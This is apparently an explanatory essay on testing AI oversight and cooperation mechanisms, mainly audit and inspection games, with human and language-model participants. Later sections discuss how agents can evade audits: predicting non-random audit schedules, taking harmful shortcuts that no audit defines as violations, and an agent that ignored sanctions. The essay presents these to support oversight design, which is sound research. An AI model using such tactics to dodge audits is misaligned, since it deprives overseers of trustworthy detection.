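# Testing AI oversight and cooperation mechanisms with experimental economics and language-model participants

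## What laboratory economics can test about AI systems

Experimental economics is the branch of economics that studies trading, bargaining, voting and cooperation by having people do these things in a laboratory, with goals and rules that the experimenter has chosen. It began with classroom exercises in the 1940s and 1950s, and it has since become a way to try out auctions and electricity markets before anyone introduces them. In recent years researchers have also run such experiments with language models among the participants. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. The text it receives, including any instructions about its role and goals, is the prompt. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by posting a bid or running code, without a person approving each one.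 (Economists use the same word for any decision-maker, human or not.)

Many proposals for overseeing AI systems, or for making them cooperate, are rules with incentives attached, and a rule that looks sound in theory can fail once agents act under it. Suppose an AI system gains *g* by passing off a faulty report as a good one, an auditor checks a fraction *p* of all reports, and a system caught cheating loses the gain and pays a fine *f*. Cheating then yields (1 − *p*)*g* − *pf* on average. If the auditor checks one report in ten, any fine above nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. This calculation is correct, but the audits could still fail to deter cheating. The auditor may stop reading carefully after fifty clean reports, the system may be able to tell which reports the auditor will open, or a language model may not weigh the fine in the way the formula assumes.

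In *CoopEval*, the computer scientists Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by acting selfishly although all do better if all cooperate. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up one unit and the other player gains two. With no further rules, the models defected throughout. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, a visible reputation, a mediator to whom players could hand their decision, or binding contracts. They proved that under each mechanism, rational players can sustain any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, meaning a state in which no player gains by changing course alone. Although this result holds for all four, contracts and mediation worked best in play, and cooperation based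 on repetition dropped sharply when the co-players varied. Part of the reason may be that the proof establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists but not which equilibrium a given set of players will reach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection by everyone is also an equilibrium.

Design errors can be expensive to discover after deployment. Vernon Smith's Nobel lecture on his laboratory work, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2002), discusses California's electricity reform, which freed wholesale prices while regulators continued to fix retail prices. When low rainfall, hot weather and generator maintenance coincided, wholesale prices soared, customers had no reason to use less at the peak, and the distributors lost an estimated $15 billion. Smith blames the fixed retail price, though he acknowledges that the more common explanation is a rule that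 kept utilities from signing long-term supply contracts. Either way, the reform was badly designed, and the state found out only after putting it into use. Smith notes that laboratory experiments expose such errors at very low cost and let designers test the corrections too.

### Environment, mechanism and behaviour

In *Economics in the Laboratory*, Smith (2007) divides every economic experiment into an environment, a mechanism and behaviour. The environment, which the experimenter fixes before play starts, consists of who takes part, what each participant knows, and what each outcome is worth to each of them. The mechanism, which Smith and most economists call the institution, is the set of rules that determines which messages participants may send (a bid, an acceptance, a vote), who sees them, and when a message becomes binding. Behaviour is what the participants then do. The experimenter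 controls the environment and the mechanism and observes the behaviour.

In this scheme, participant *i* sends the message *x*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ(*e*, *m*), where *e* is the environment and *m* is the mechanism, and the outcome is *y* = *m*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The mechanism both affects which messages participants send and converts those messages into an outcome. A designer can work out the conversion by reading the rules, but an analysis on paper has to assume how participants will respond to them, usually by taking everyone to be rational. An experiment that runs two mechanisms in the same environment, with participants from the same pool, captures both effects. Because only the mechanism differs, the difference in outcome, or treatment effect, can be attributed to it. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, went further and wrote that he knew of no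 other way to learn why institutions produce the outcomes they do.

The political scientist Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a comparison of this sort with language models as the traders. Four buyers had reservation values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 for one unit of a good, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The maximum total gain is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from three trades, because the fourth buyer values the good at less than the fourth seller's cost. Allocative efficiency is the traders' total realised gain divided by 120. Chupilkin changed only the trading rule and kept the values, costs, number of traders and payoff instructions the same.

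| Trading rule | Efficiency | Trades per period (best possible: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: sealed bids and asks, highest bids matched to lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Double auction: traders arrive in random order and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offer: sellers post prices, buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bid: buyers post prices, sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
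| Bilateral bargaining: random pairs, one proposal from each side | 56.4% | 1.91 |

Supply and demand were identical in the call market and in bargaining, so they cannot explain the 32-point gap between the two. Bargaining produced more trades than the posted-price rules but realised smaller gains, presumably because random pairing uses up high-value buyers on high-cost sellers. The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers took 83.7% when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. Human traders show the same pattern, but more weakly. In *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science*, Bergstrom (2002) recounts Smith's 1964 finding that contracts favoured whichever side had to stay silent, though the price difference was small and efficiency matched that of the double auction.

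These averages pool four models from 2025 that differ considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised every available gain in the call market but only 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction (81.4%) than in the call market (63.8%). Each model traded in ten markets under each rule, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a reversal this large means that a ranking of mechanisms found with one set of participants may not hold for another. How much the participants matter also depends on the rules. Smith's Nobel lecture describes experiments by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which simple programs that bid at random, constrained only never to trade at a loss, still achieved high efficiency in a double auction. That efficiency came mostly from the auction's rules. Chupilkin's double auction gave each trader a single turn per period, which probably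 left more to the trader's judgement.

### From the classroom market to the wind tunnel

The method goes back to Edward Chamberlin, who published the results of a series of classroom markets at Harvard in 1948. Chamberlin gave each student a card with a buying value or a selling cost and let the students walk around the room and haggle in pairs. He knew the supply and demand curves from the cards, so he could calculate the price and quantity that competitive theory predicts. The students made more trades than predicted in 39 of 46 sessions and never made fewer, and they traded at widely different prices. Chamberlin concluded that economists had unconsciously assumed that traders know the equilibrium, when real traders do not. Almost nobody took up the idea. By Bergstrom's count, other authors cited the article four times before 1962.

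Smith had taken part in the exercise as a graduate student. In 1955 he decided that the experiment was a good idea but used the wrong trading rules. To show that markets cannot reach equilibrium, he reasoned, an experimenter should choose the rules most favourable to reaching it and show that markets still fail to do so. He therefore had traders call out their bids and offers to the whole room, and he reopened the market for several trading "days" with the same cards so that traders could learn from the day before. Smith (1962) reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* that prices in most of these markets moved towards the predicted equilibrium. Researchers have since studied competitive markets with language models as the traders, as in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026).

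Smith's comparison with Chamberlin falls short of the previous section's standard. Smith introduced public bids and repetition together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Smith himself could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium without some of the learning that repetition allows. His 1964 markets isolate the effect of a rule much better because they varied only who could make an offer.

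Experimenters later turned from testing theories to testing designs, and the laboratory became known as a "wind tunnel". According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2002 award, Smith evaluated ways of allocating airport time slots and of organising energy markets in Australia and New Zealand, where the results influenced the markets adopted. Bergstrom relates that laboratory tests also helped expose potential flaws in early designs for Britain's 2000 auction of mobile-phone licences. The case for testing is strongest where theory cannot provide an answer, and Smith thinks most practical designs are far too complicated for formal analysis. The designers build a version, run it, change the rules based on the results and run it again. Once the rules are in use, factors that nobody thought to include in the laboratory will change them further.

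Stephen Rassenti, Smith and Bart Wilson ran one such test on the California problem. They built a wholesale electricity market with five human suppliers, in which buyers could interrupt 16% of peak demand. In one treatment, software played the buyers and revealed all demand at the market price. In the other, four people played the buyers and could bid strategically to get a lower price. With software buyers, prices averaged far above the competitive level and swung widely. With human buyers, prices came close to that level and the swings almost disappeared. The experiment came after the crisis, so it is evidence that a laboratory can reproduce such a failure and test a remedy, but not that an experiment would have given warning of it. The second treatment also replaced software with people at the same time as it allowed strategic bidding, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.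 Experiments on AI that mix programs and humans will face the same difficulty.

### Mechanisms for oversight and for cooperation

An oversight mechanism is a set of rules that one party uses to constrain another, usually while knowing less or being less able at the task. In an audit, the overseer inspects a share of the work and penalises the faults it finds. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict determines their payoffs. A veto lets the overseer block an action before it takes effect. Under liability, whoever built or deployed the system pays for the harm it has caused.

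Cooperation mechanisms apply where no party is in charge and the parties' interests partly conflict. Punishment lets a participant give up some of its own payoff to reduce the payoff of another who has taken advantage. Contracts make payments between players depend on the actions they choose; in *CoopEval*, these payments sum to zero. Under a reputation rule, players meet new partners and see how those partners acted before. Disclosure rules specify what each participant must reveal about itself, such as its instructions or past failures. Some of these mechanisms overlap with oversight. Liability resembles a contract that the law imposes, and a disclosure rule can serve a regulator as well as a trading partner.

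For both kinds of mechanism, a laboratory experimenter can know the correct result in advance, which is rarely possible in deployment. Chamberlin could score his markets because he had written the cards. An experimenter who plants the faults in a set of reports likewise knows how many an audit missed, and one who chooses a debate question with a known answer knows whether the judge got it right. In ordinary use, an overseer who misses a fault usually does not learn that there was one.

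### Three roles for a language model

A language model can serve in an experiment as a target model, a stand-in or a delegate. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes them both as "synthetic stand-ins" for human participants and as "experimental agents in their own right". Evidence that supports one of these two uses may provide no support for the other.

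A target model is one whose own behaviour is the subject of the study, like the six models in *CoopEval*. If target models defect where people would cooperate, that is a finding about the models, not a flaw in the experiment, because the mechanism will have to work on the models as they are. However, the experimenter must show that the model tested behaves like the one that will be deployed, with similar prompts, tools and partners. A result for one model may not carry over to its successor, or to the same model with a longer prompt.

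Researchers who use language models as stand-ins to learn about humans need models that behave like humans in the respect under study. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, describe a market their group ran for an asset whose fundamental value, the worth of its future payments, stayed constant at 14. Across 19 sessions, human traders typically bid the price up to about three times that value before it crashed. Six language models, prompted with the instructions written for humans, mostly traded near the fundamental value, and none reproduced the size or course of the human bubble. If a regulator used these models to test whether a new trading rule prevents bubbles, even a useless rule would appear to work, because there was hardly a bubble to prevent. The same data are still good evidence about a market in which these models will be the traders.

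A designer choosing between two auction formats can use language models in place of people if the models' results rank the formats in the same order as human results, even if the models consistently bid too high or too low. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports this partial agreement. Henning and Camerer are optimistic that better prompts will bring models closer to human data.

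A delegate acts for a particular person. Suppose a buyer tells a model that she will pay up to $400 for a used bicycle and leaves it to bargain with the seller. The evidence should show how well the model serves her: whether it pays no more than $400, whether it keeps that limit from the seller, and how much of the available gain it secures for her. It need not haggle as she would, and she may have chosen it because it haggles better. An experimenter can measure all of this by paying the buyer the difference between $400 and the price, which gives her a known and real interest in the outcome. Experimenters also need to observe the seller, who may treat the delegate differently from the buyer it represents. Henning and Camerer cite studies in which people disliked bargaining with AI and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

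A single experiment can use models in more than one role. In a test of debate, the two debating models are targets. A third model might judge them because human judges are slow and expensive. If the finished mechanism will have a human judge, the model judge is a stand-in, and its verdicts are evidence only to the extent that people would have reached the same ones. If the deployed system will use a model as judge, the third model is also a target, and no comparison with people is necessary.

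## Turning a mechanism into a game with a measurable outcome

The audit calculation in the previous section treated the share of reports the auditor checks as fixed. In practice, auditors decide how often to check, and they check less when they rarely find anything. To test an audit rule, an experimenter therefore has to write it as a game in which the auditor is also a player with payoffs. The experimenter states the claim under test, lists the players and their actions, specifies what each player knows, sets the payoffs, derives what theory predicts, and chooses an outcome measure and comparison conditions. The worked example below and its numbers are invented.

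### From a claim to a payoff table

An experiment can test a claim that names a change, an outcome and a direction, such as "raising the penalty for a violation lowers the share of rounds in which the agent commits one." A claim like "audits keep AI agents honest" is too vague for any result to contradict.

The example has two players, an agent that does work and an overseer who may audit it. In each round the agent either complies or commits a violation, such as reporting tests it never ran, and the overseer either audits or does not. They choose at the same time, and both know all the payoffs. The agent learns after each round whether there was an audit, but the overseer learns of a violation only by catching it.

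An undetected violation earns the agent 4. If the overseer catches it, the agent loses 12 instead. Compliance earns nothing. Every violation costs the overseer 5. An audit costs 1 and catches a violation with probability 0.8, in which case the overseer recovers the 5. The average payoffs are then:

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −8.8, overseer −2 | agent 4, overseer −5 |
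| Agent complies | agent 0, overseer −1 | agent 0, overseer 0 |

The −8.8, for instance, is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 12. People, language models or a mixture can play this game with the same table, but they may not care about the payoffs in it. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society of AI agents, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one experiment and kept committing crimes. Its profile asked it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty. Later sections cover how to make participants care about the payoffs.

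### What theory predicts

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always complies, audits are a waste and the overseer stops auditing. The agent then does better by violating, which makes audits worthwhile again. The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with a fixed probability. Each probability must leave the other player indifferent between their two actions, since a player who strictly preferred one would take it every time.

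If the overseer audits a fraction *a* of rounds, a violation earns the agent on average

(1 − 0.8*a*) × 4 − 0.8*a* × 12 = 4 − 0.8*a* × 16.

Compliance earns 0, so the agent is indifferent when *a* = 4/(0.8 × 16) = 0.3125. If the agent violates in a fraction *v* of rounds, an audit costs the overseer 1 and recovers 0.8 × 5 × *v* on average, so the overseer is indifferent when *v* = 1/(0.8 × 5) = 0.25.

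The agent's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If the penalty rises to 28, the audit rate falls by half to 4/(0.8 × 32) = 0.15625, so the overseer spends less on audits, but the violation rate stays at 0.25.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse the same kind of game between a "solver", a model that answers questions, and an "auditor" that may challenge its answers. Their version adds a cost for false accusations, and again stronger penalties weaken the incentive to audit. They point out that players who adjust gradually, as models do in training, will not in general settle at the mixed equilibrium. Experimenters should therefore record play round by round, since an average near 25% could come from long swings between honest and dishonest periods.

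The prediction about penalties depends on the fine going to nobody. If the overseer kept it, catching a violation would bring in 5 + 12 = 17, and the predicted violation rate would be 1/(0.8 × 17), or about 7%. Raising the penalty to 28 would then cut the rate to about 4%. A description of the mechanism is therefore incomplete if it includes a fine but doesn't specify who receives it.

### Overseers who commit in advance

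The equilibrium assumes that the overseer decides afresh in each round. If the overseer can instead announce a binding audit rate just above 0.3125, violations lose the agent money on average, so the agent stops committing them. The overseer then pays about 0.31 per round for audits, compared with an average loss of 1.25 in the equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) traces this result to Michael Maschler, who observed that an inspector can obtain legal behaviour with certainty by committing to essentially the same mixed strategy as in the equilibrium.

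Once the agent complies, every further audit costs 1 and finds nothing, so the overseer would like to stop. Models of this kind therefore require that the leader, known as a Stackelberg leader, cannot go back on the commitment, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains. The simplest way to ensure this in a laboratory is to have the overseer choose an audit rate and software carry out the audits. The rate has to be above 0.3125 because at exactly that rate the agent is indifferent and might not comply. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) assumes that in such cases the agents pick the equilibrium most harmful to the overseer.

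Real participants probably need an audit rate well above the theoretical threshold, and how far above has to be found by experiment. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people decide whether to comply under preset inspection probabilities and fines, and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted. Suppose the agent in the example violates with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where *u* is its expected gain from a violation. Such an agent responds to incentives but often makes mistakes when little is at stake. It would violate half the time at an audit rate of 0.3125, about 15% of the time at 0.45, and about 2% at 0.6. A test of commitment should therefore try several announced rates, not only the one derived from theory.

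A related difficulty arises when agents must infer the audit rate from experience. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment can do badly when the other side sees only a limited number of the leader's choices. If the overseer in the example audits at a rate of 0.33, an agent that has watched ten rounds has a 57% chance of having seen three or fewer audits. An agent that treated this observed frequency as the true rate would conclude that it is better off committing violations.

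### Outcome measures and comparison conditions

The derivations give a prediction for each condition the experimenter might run. The table adds two conditions, one in which a third party pays the overseer a bounty of 5 for every catch and another in which software chooses every action by coin toss.

| Condition | Audit rate | Violation rate | Caught per 100 rounds | Missed per 100 rounds | Overseer's average payoff |
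|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits possible | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | −5 |
| Penalty 12 | 31.3% | 25% | 6.3 | 18.8 | −1.25 |
| Penalty 28 | 15.6% | 25% | 3.1 | 21.9 | −1.25 |
| Penalty 12, bounty 5 | 31.3% | 12.5% | 3.1 | 9.4 | −0.63 |
| Penalty 12, binding announced rate | just above 31.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | about −0.31 |
| Penalty 12, random players | 50% | 50% | 20 | 30 | −2 |

An experimenter sees every choice and can count all violations, which is a better measure than counting only those caught. Outside the laboratory, caught violations are often the only ones on record. The larger penalty and the bounty each halve the number caught, but only the bounty also halves the number committed. The larger penalty leaves that number unchanged and causes the overseer to miss more violations. In *Method in Experiment* (2002), Smith recalls a prominent theorist who objected that someone who knows the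 best outcome can impose it and needs no mechanism, but a designer has that knowledge only in the laboratory.

A single measure, such as the share of wrong answers, can still mislead when participants have other ways to improve it, such as declining to answer. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor on programming problems and scored each result: 1.0 for a correct answer that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 for an error the auditor catches, 0.1 if the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1.0 for an error the auditor misses. When they adjusted the rewards during training, the share of problems with a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a different set of problems, the same solver gave far fewer wrong answers than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward (57% against 84%), but its total score was lower because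 it declined to answer much more often. Each method had only one training run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Each comparison condition in the table rules out a different explanation. Without audits, the agent should always violate. If participants comply anyway, from honesty or because they misread the instructions, then low violation rates under audits don't show that the audits work. Random players show what the rules produce without any strategy. They violate half the time whatever the penalty, so they generate more catches than any other condition. The bounty is a rival mechanism. A designer with a limited budget needs to know whether money does more good as a bounty or as a larger fine, as well as whether each is better than doing nothing.

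Another option is to script one side of the game. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play 150 rounds as an employee who chooses to work or shirk, against an algorithm that decided when to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human participants. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but matched them when prompted to predict the employer's next move before choosing. A scripted opponent makes results comparable across participants, although it can't show how a real overseer would react. The choice of measure also matters. The researchers used the employee's earnings to measure strategic skill, but for someone designing oversight, high earnings mean the employee is good at outguessing the inspector.

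All these conditions change the mechanism but keep the agent's gain from a violation at 4. Healy's lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (2026) distinguish experiments that vary the mechanism from those that vary the environment. The gain is also worth varying, because a real overseer seldom knows it. If the gain were 8, the agent would be indifferent between violating and complying at an audit rate of 0.5, so an announced rate of 0.35 would not deter an agent who calculated correctly.

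### What people did in inspection games

Economists call these inspection games and have tested their main predictions on people. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran ten sessions with 196 participants in Leipzig. Half of the participants could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft earned 5, while an inspection cost 5 and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 for fifteen rounds and 25 for another fifteen, and the researchers reversed the order in half of the sessions. In equilibrium, the larger fine should reduce inspections from 83% to 20% of rounds and leave thefts at 50%.

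Inspections fell less than predicted, and thefts also fell. The fine appears to have affected theft more than inspection, roughly the reverse of what the theory predicts. The paper concludes that punishment deters because people are not fully strategic, whereas fully rational inspectors would have cut inspections until theft was profitable again.

That conclusion may depend on how long people play. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, apparently an analysis of the same experiment, found that people learn slowly in inspection games. Fifteen rounds may be too few for inspectors to discover how far they can cut back, and overseers who audit an AI system thousands of times a day would get much more practice. But Rauhut and Junker told inspectors after each round what their inspectee had done, and overseers in deployment rarely get such feedback. The evidence is also weaker than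 it would be with 196 independent participants. The researchers rematched people within each session in every round, so only the ten sessions are independent observations. The statistical model accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for the dependence within sessions.

The bounty condition also has a human counterpart. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) gave inspectors larger rewards in an experiment with 200 participants. Crime fell, as theory predicts, but inspections increased, where theory predicts no change. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory requires, and also to their own, which should have no effect in equilibrium. This is mostly good for a designer, since larger fines and larger rewards for inspectors both reduced crime.

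Bonuses for good behaviour worked less well than fines. Suppose the overseer in the example must pay the agent 1 whenever an audit finds it compliant. Audits then cost the most when the agent behaves well, and the violation rate at which the overseer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing rises from 25% to 40%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) derives the general prediction that bonuses encourage violations and fines deter them. The prediction about fines presumably assumes that the inspector collects them. In the paper's experiment, fines did deter violations. According to *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing on the study, bonuses did not make employees work harder, and joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. But fines lowered employees' earnings, so whether they were an improvement depends on whose payoffs the outcome measure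 includes.

The inspector's own payoffs matter just as much. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment with 675 participants in which one player could take money meant for a charity and another, the enforcer, chose how likely detection would be. When a participant had chosen the penalty deliberately, enforcers combined higher penalties with more detection, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. But enforcers paid for detection and earned nothing from a catch, so they had no financial reason to monitor, and concern for the charity or a sense of duty may have driven their choices. The result also rests on few cases at the highest penalty, which only four groups chose. Potential offenders took the money less often when the penalty was higher, although they did not infer from a higher penalty that detection was more likely.

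Laboratory evidence on commitment is more limited. *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015) compared environmental agencies that had to carry out their announced inspections with agencies that could secretly skip them. Measuring overall pollution before inspecting individual firms improved efficiency, but by less than expected when the agency could not commit. An experiment on announced audits should therefore include a condition in which the announcement does not bind the auditor.

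### Language models as agent and overseer

Language models also respond to their own payoffs when, in theory, they should not. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models in a game in which, as in the audit example, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. He raised one player's prize for a particular match, which should leave that player's choices at 50–50. With the largest prize, all six models chose the better-paid action at least 95% of the time when they could reason first, and 96% of people chose it in an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. A model in the agent's role may therefore respond to a larger penalty much as Rauhut and Junker's participants did.

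The overseer's role causes a separate problem because predictable audits are easy to evade. Foster told the models to pick an action with a stated probability. Without a random number generator, most of them almost always picked whichever action was more likely, so an overseer model told to audit 31% of the time might never audit. Showing the models their past choices replaced this error with a different one. With a stated probability of one third, Google's Gemma 4 chose the action exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. An agent facing such an overseer could count the audits and tell when the remaining rounds were safe. A random number generator reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Unless the experimenter is testing the model's ability to randomise, they should let it choose an audit rate and use software to decide at random when to audit.

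Averages can also hide that a model is ignoring the game. In the version with equal prizes, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster listed each action first half of the time, the pooled result was exactly 50%, which is also the equilibrium. Experimenters need to vary the order and labels of the actions, but they must also report the results for each order separately.

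### What the abstract game leaves out

In the example, the agent can only comply or commit a violation that the audit can detect. Suppose it finds a third option, a harmful shortcut that earns 3 and that no audit catches because nobody thought to define it as a violation. The agent now never complies, since the shortcut always earns more than compliance. In the new equilibrium it takes the shortcut in 75% of rounds and commits the old violation in the other 25%, and the audit rate falls to about 8%. Catches drop from 6.3 to 1.6 per 100 rounds, so oversight appears to have improved. The game can also leave out a player. In another experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a human operator cheated rather than an agent, and a game between agent and overseer doesn't include the operator.

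In his 1980 paper, Smith replies to such complaints that an experiment should be relevant to its purpose and need not look realistic. He asks the critic whether the missing feature is part of the theory under test. If it is not, the complaint applies to the theory as much as to the experiment. He then asks for field evidence that the feature matters. If there is such evidence, the feature belongs in the theory; otherwise the complaint is speculation. Artificial conditions can even be useful. Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel studied markets with two or three sellers of identical products, which hardly exist outside the laboratory, and found that competition tended to drive prices down to the competitive level. Smith suggests that such markets are rare for this reason, since sellers in them have a strong incentive to make their products different.

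A bare game with two known actions is a fair test of the prediction that a larger penalty lowers audits and leaves violations unchanged, because the prediction is about such a game. The same game doesn't test the claim that audits will keep a deployed coding agent honest, because that claim assumes the agent has no profitable shortcut. An experimenter can test that claim by giving participants an open-ended task and scoring the result instead of the action. Agarwal and colleagues did this by running the solver's code against tests, so wrong code counted as wrong however the solver had arrived at it. They acknowledge that programming gives unusually clean feedback. Even there, code with a fault that the tests don't cover would count as correct.

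## Setting the motives of human participants

The predictions for the audit game in the previous section hold only if the players want the payoffs in its table, and a person who takes part out of curiosity or for course credit may not. Experimental economists therefore pay participants in cash according to the table. In this method, called induced value, the experimenter attaches money to outcomes on a known schedule and can then treat the schedule as the participant's goal. Smith developed the idea in seminars at Purdue University between 1964 and 1967 and published it in the paper *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976).

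### Deriving demand from a payment schedule

The derivation in Smith's 1980 paper starts with a buyer of an abstract good. The experimenter promises to pay the buyer *R*(*q*) for acquiring *q* units, and each further unit adds less than the one before. If the market price is *p*, the buyer ends up with *R*(*q*) − *pq* in cash. The experimenter doesn't know what cash is worth to this person, so that value is an unknown function *U*, and the buyer chooses *q* to maximise *U*[*R*(*q*) − *pq*]. At the maximum,

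[*R*′(*q*) − *p*] × *U*′ = 0.

If the buyer prefers more money to less, *U*′ is positive, so the equation holds only when *R*′(*q*) = *p*. The buyer keeps buying until the payment received for the next unit falls to the price, so the quantity bought doesn't depend on the buyer's unknown attitude to money. If *R*(*q*) = 10*q* − *q*², then *R*′(*q*) = 10 − 2*q*, and at a price of 4 a rich buyer and a poor one both buy three units. Adding up the buyers' quantities at each price gives the market's demand curve.

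Smith shows that the same cancellation works for a public good, which everyone in a group receives once the group provides it. If a participant's payment depends on how much of the private good they keep and how much of the public good the group provides, the payment schedule alone determines how much of one they would give up for the other. An experimenter can therefore control the conflict of interest in a cooperation game, just as they can control demand in a market.

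The derivation assumes that the buyer knows what each choice will pay. In the audit game, a violation is a gamble, so attitudes to money matter again. At an audit rate of 0.3125, a violation earns nothing on average, and a participant who dislikes risk will strictly prefer to comply. *Incentives* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2019) discusses the remedy of paying in lottery chances, where each point adds the same amount to the probability of winning a fixed prize. A participant who wants the best chance of winning should then judge a gamble by the average number of points it yields.

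### Four conditions for control

In his early papers, Smith stated one condition for induced value, nonsatiation. In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), he added saliency, dominance and privacy, which he credited to the economist Louis Wilde.

Nonsatiation means that a person given a costless choice between two options always takes the one that pays more. This condition makes *U*′ positive in the derivation. Cash meets it better than points do. Smith warned in 1976 that participants may soon have enough of "point" profits, and a fine in points will not deter someone who no longer wants more of them.

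A reward is salient if it depends on what the participant does and the participant understands how. Healy gives the show-up fee as an example of a payment that is not salient. An auditor paid a flat $20 per session has no financial reason to open any reports. Making sure participants understand the rules is harder than arranging the payment. Cox and Sadiraj note that higher pay may lead a distracted participant to study the rules, but it will not help one who has misread them and is confident they understand. Practice rounds are more useful for that participant.

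Dominance requires the reward to outweigh the effort, boredom and anything else participants dislike about the task. In two of the markets in Smith's 1980 paper, traders received a commission of 5 cents per trade on top of their profit. Without the commission, a buyer would gain nothing from a unit priced at exactly its value to them, and would have no reason to make the effort of bidding for it.

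The size of the reward can change behaviour drastically. Cox and Sadiraj describe experiments by Rapoport and colleagues on the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and claim a share of a growing pot. Theory predicts that the first player ends it immediately. In the last fifteen rounds, 72% of the endings came at the first move when the top prize was $2,560, but only 2.6% when it was $25.60.

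Such a strong effect is unusual. *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026) cites a review of 74 studies in which the most common result was that incentives made no difference to average performance, although they brought answers closer to the optimum. In an experiment in Nairobi, stakes above a month's pay made people think 40% longer about reasoning problems but hardly improved their answers. In another study, people paid a small amount for IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing. There is no general rule for the right amount, so an experimenter has to find it in pilot sessions.

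Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs, so they have no basis for envying or pitying each other. Cox and Sadiraj illustrate this with a market in which all buyers have the same value, all sellers have the same cost, and one side has more units to trade. In equilibrium, the side with fewer units takes the entire gain from trade. Double auctions in this market were still highly efficient when values were private and traders received small commissions. Convergence to equilibrium was harder when traders could see each other's values, apparently because they cared how the gains were split.

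The audit game cannot satisfy this condition because its equilibrium comes from each player reasoning about the other's payoffs, so both must see the whole table. Scripting one side avoids the problem if participants know that side is scripted. Experimenters can also induce concern for others deliberately and observe its effects. In Fouraker and Siegel's experiments with pairs of competing sellers, a bonus for pairs whose joint profit passed a set level produced cooperative prices, while a bonus for whichever seller in a pair earned more produced competitive ones. Sellers who knew only their own profits behaved as the theory of selfish sellers predicts.

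### Motives that payment does not remove

Smith listed three motives that can interfere with induced value: dislike of effort, enjoyment of playing, and concern for what others receive. When effort matters, a participant's utility becomes *U*(*M*, *E*), where *M* is money and *E* is the effort of earning it. The experimenter sets *M* but cannot observe how burdensome *E* is to the participant, and so never knows an action's exact net value. Smith's answer is to make the task simple and the reward large. Keeping the task simple is difficult in oversight research, because checking a long program or a technical argument is hard work.

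Smith thought that enjoying the game was harmless as long as the enjoyment rose with profit, because it then strengthened the effect of the payment. But an auditor may enjoy catching cheats, and would then audit even when audits lose money. This may partly explain why enforcers in the experiment by Friehe and colleagues paid for detection that earned them nothing.

Gneezy thinks that Smith underestimated such motives and that some of the most interesting results come from their interaction with pay. How much this matters depends on the experiment's purpose. A test of whether a larger fine lowers the audit rate needs participants who follow the payoff table. But a trial of a reporting rule for a company's own staff would forecast their behavior poorly if it suppressed their loyalty to colleagues, because they will still feel that loyalty at work.

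The wording of the instructions can also introduce motives. In 1976, Smith advised experimenters not to give an abstract good a name such as "wheat", because the name might carry a value that the experimenter didn't set. Gneezy describes an experiment by Cason and Raymond in which some participants managed power plants and traded pollution permits, while others traded "coupons" under otherwise similar rules. The plant managers under-reported more. In another pollution experiment, by Pevnitskaya and Ryvkin, environmental language led people to pollute less. It would be hard to predict from these results whether calling one player "the AI" makes an auditor more or less vigilant.

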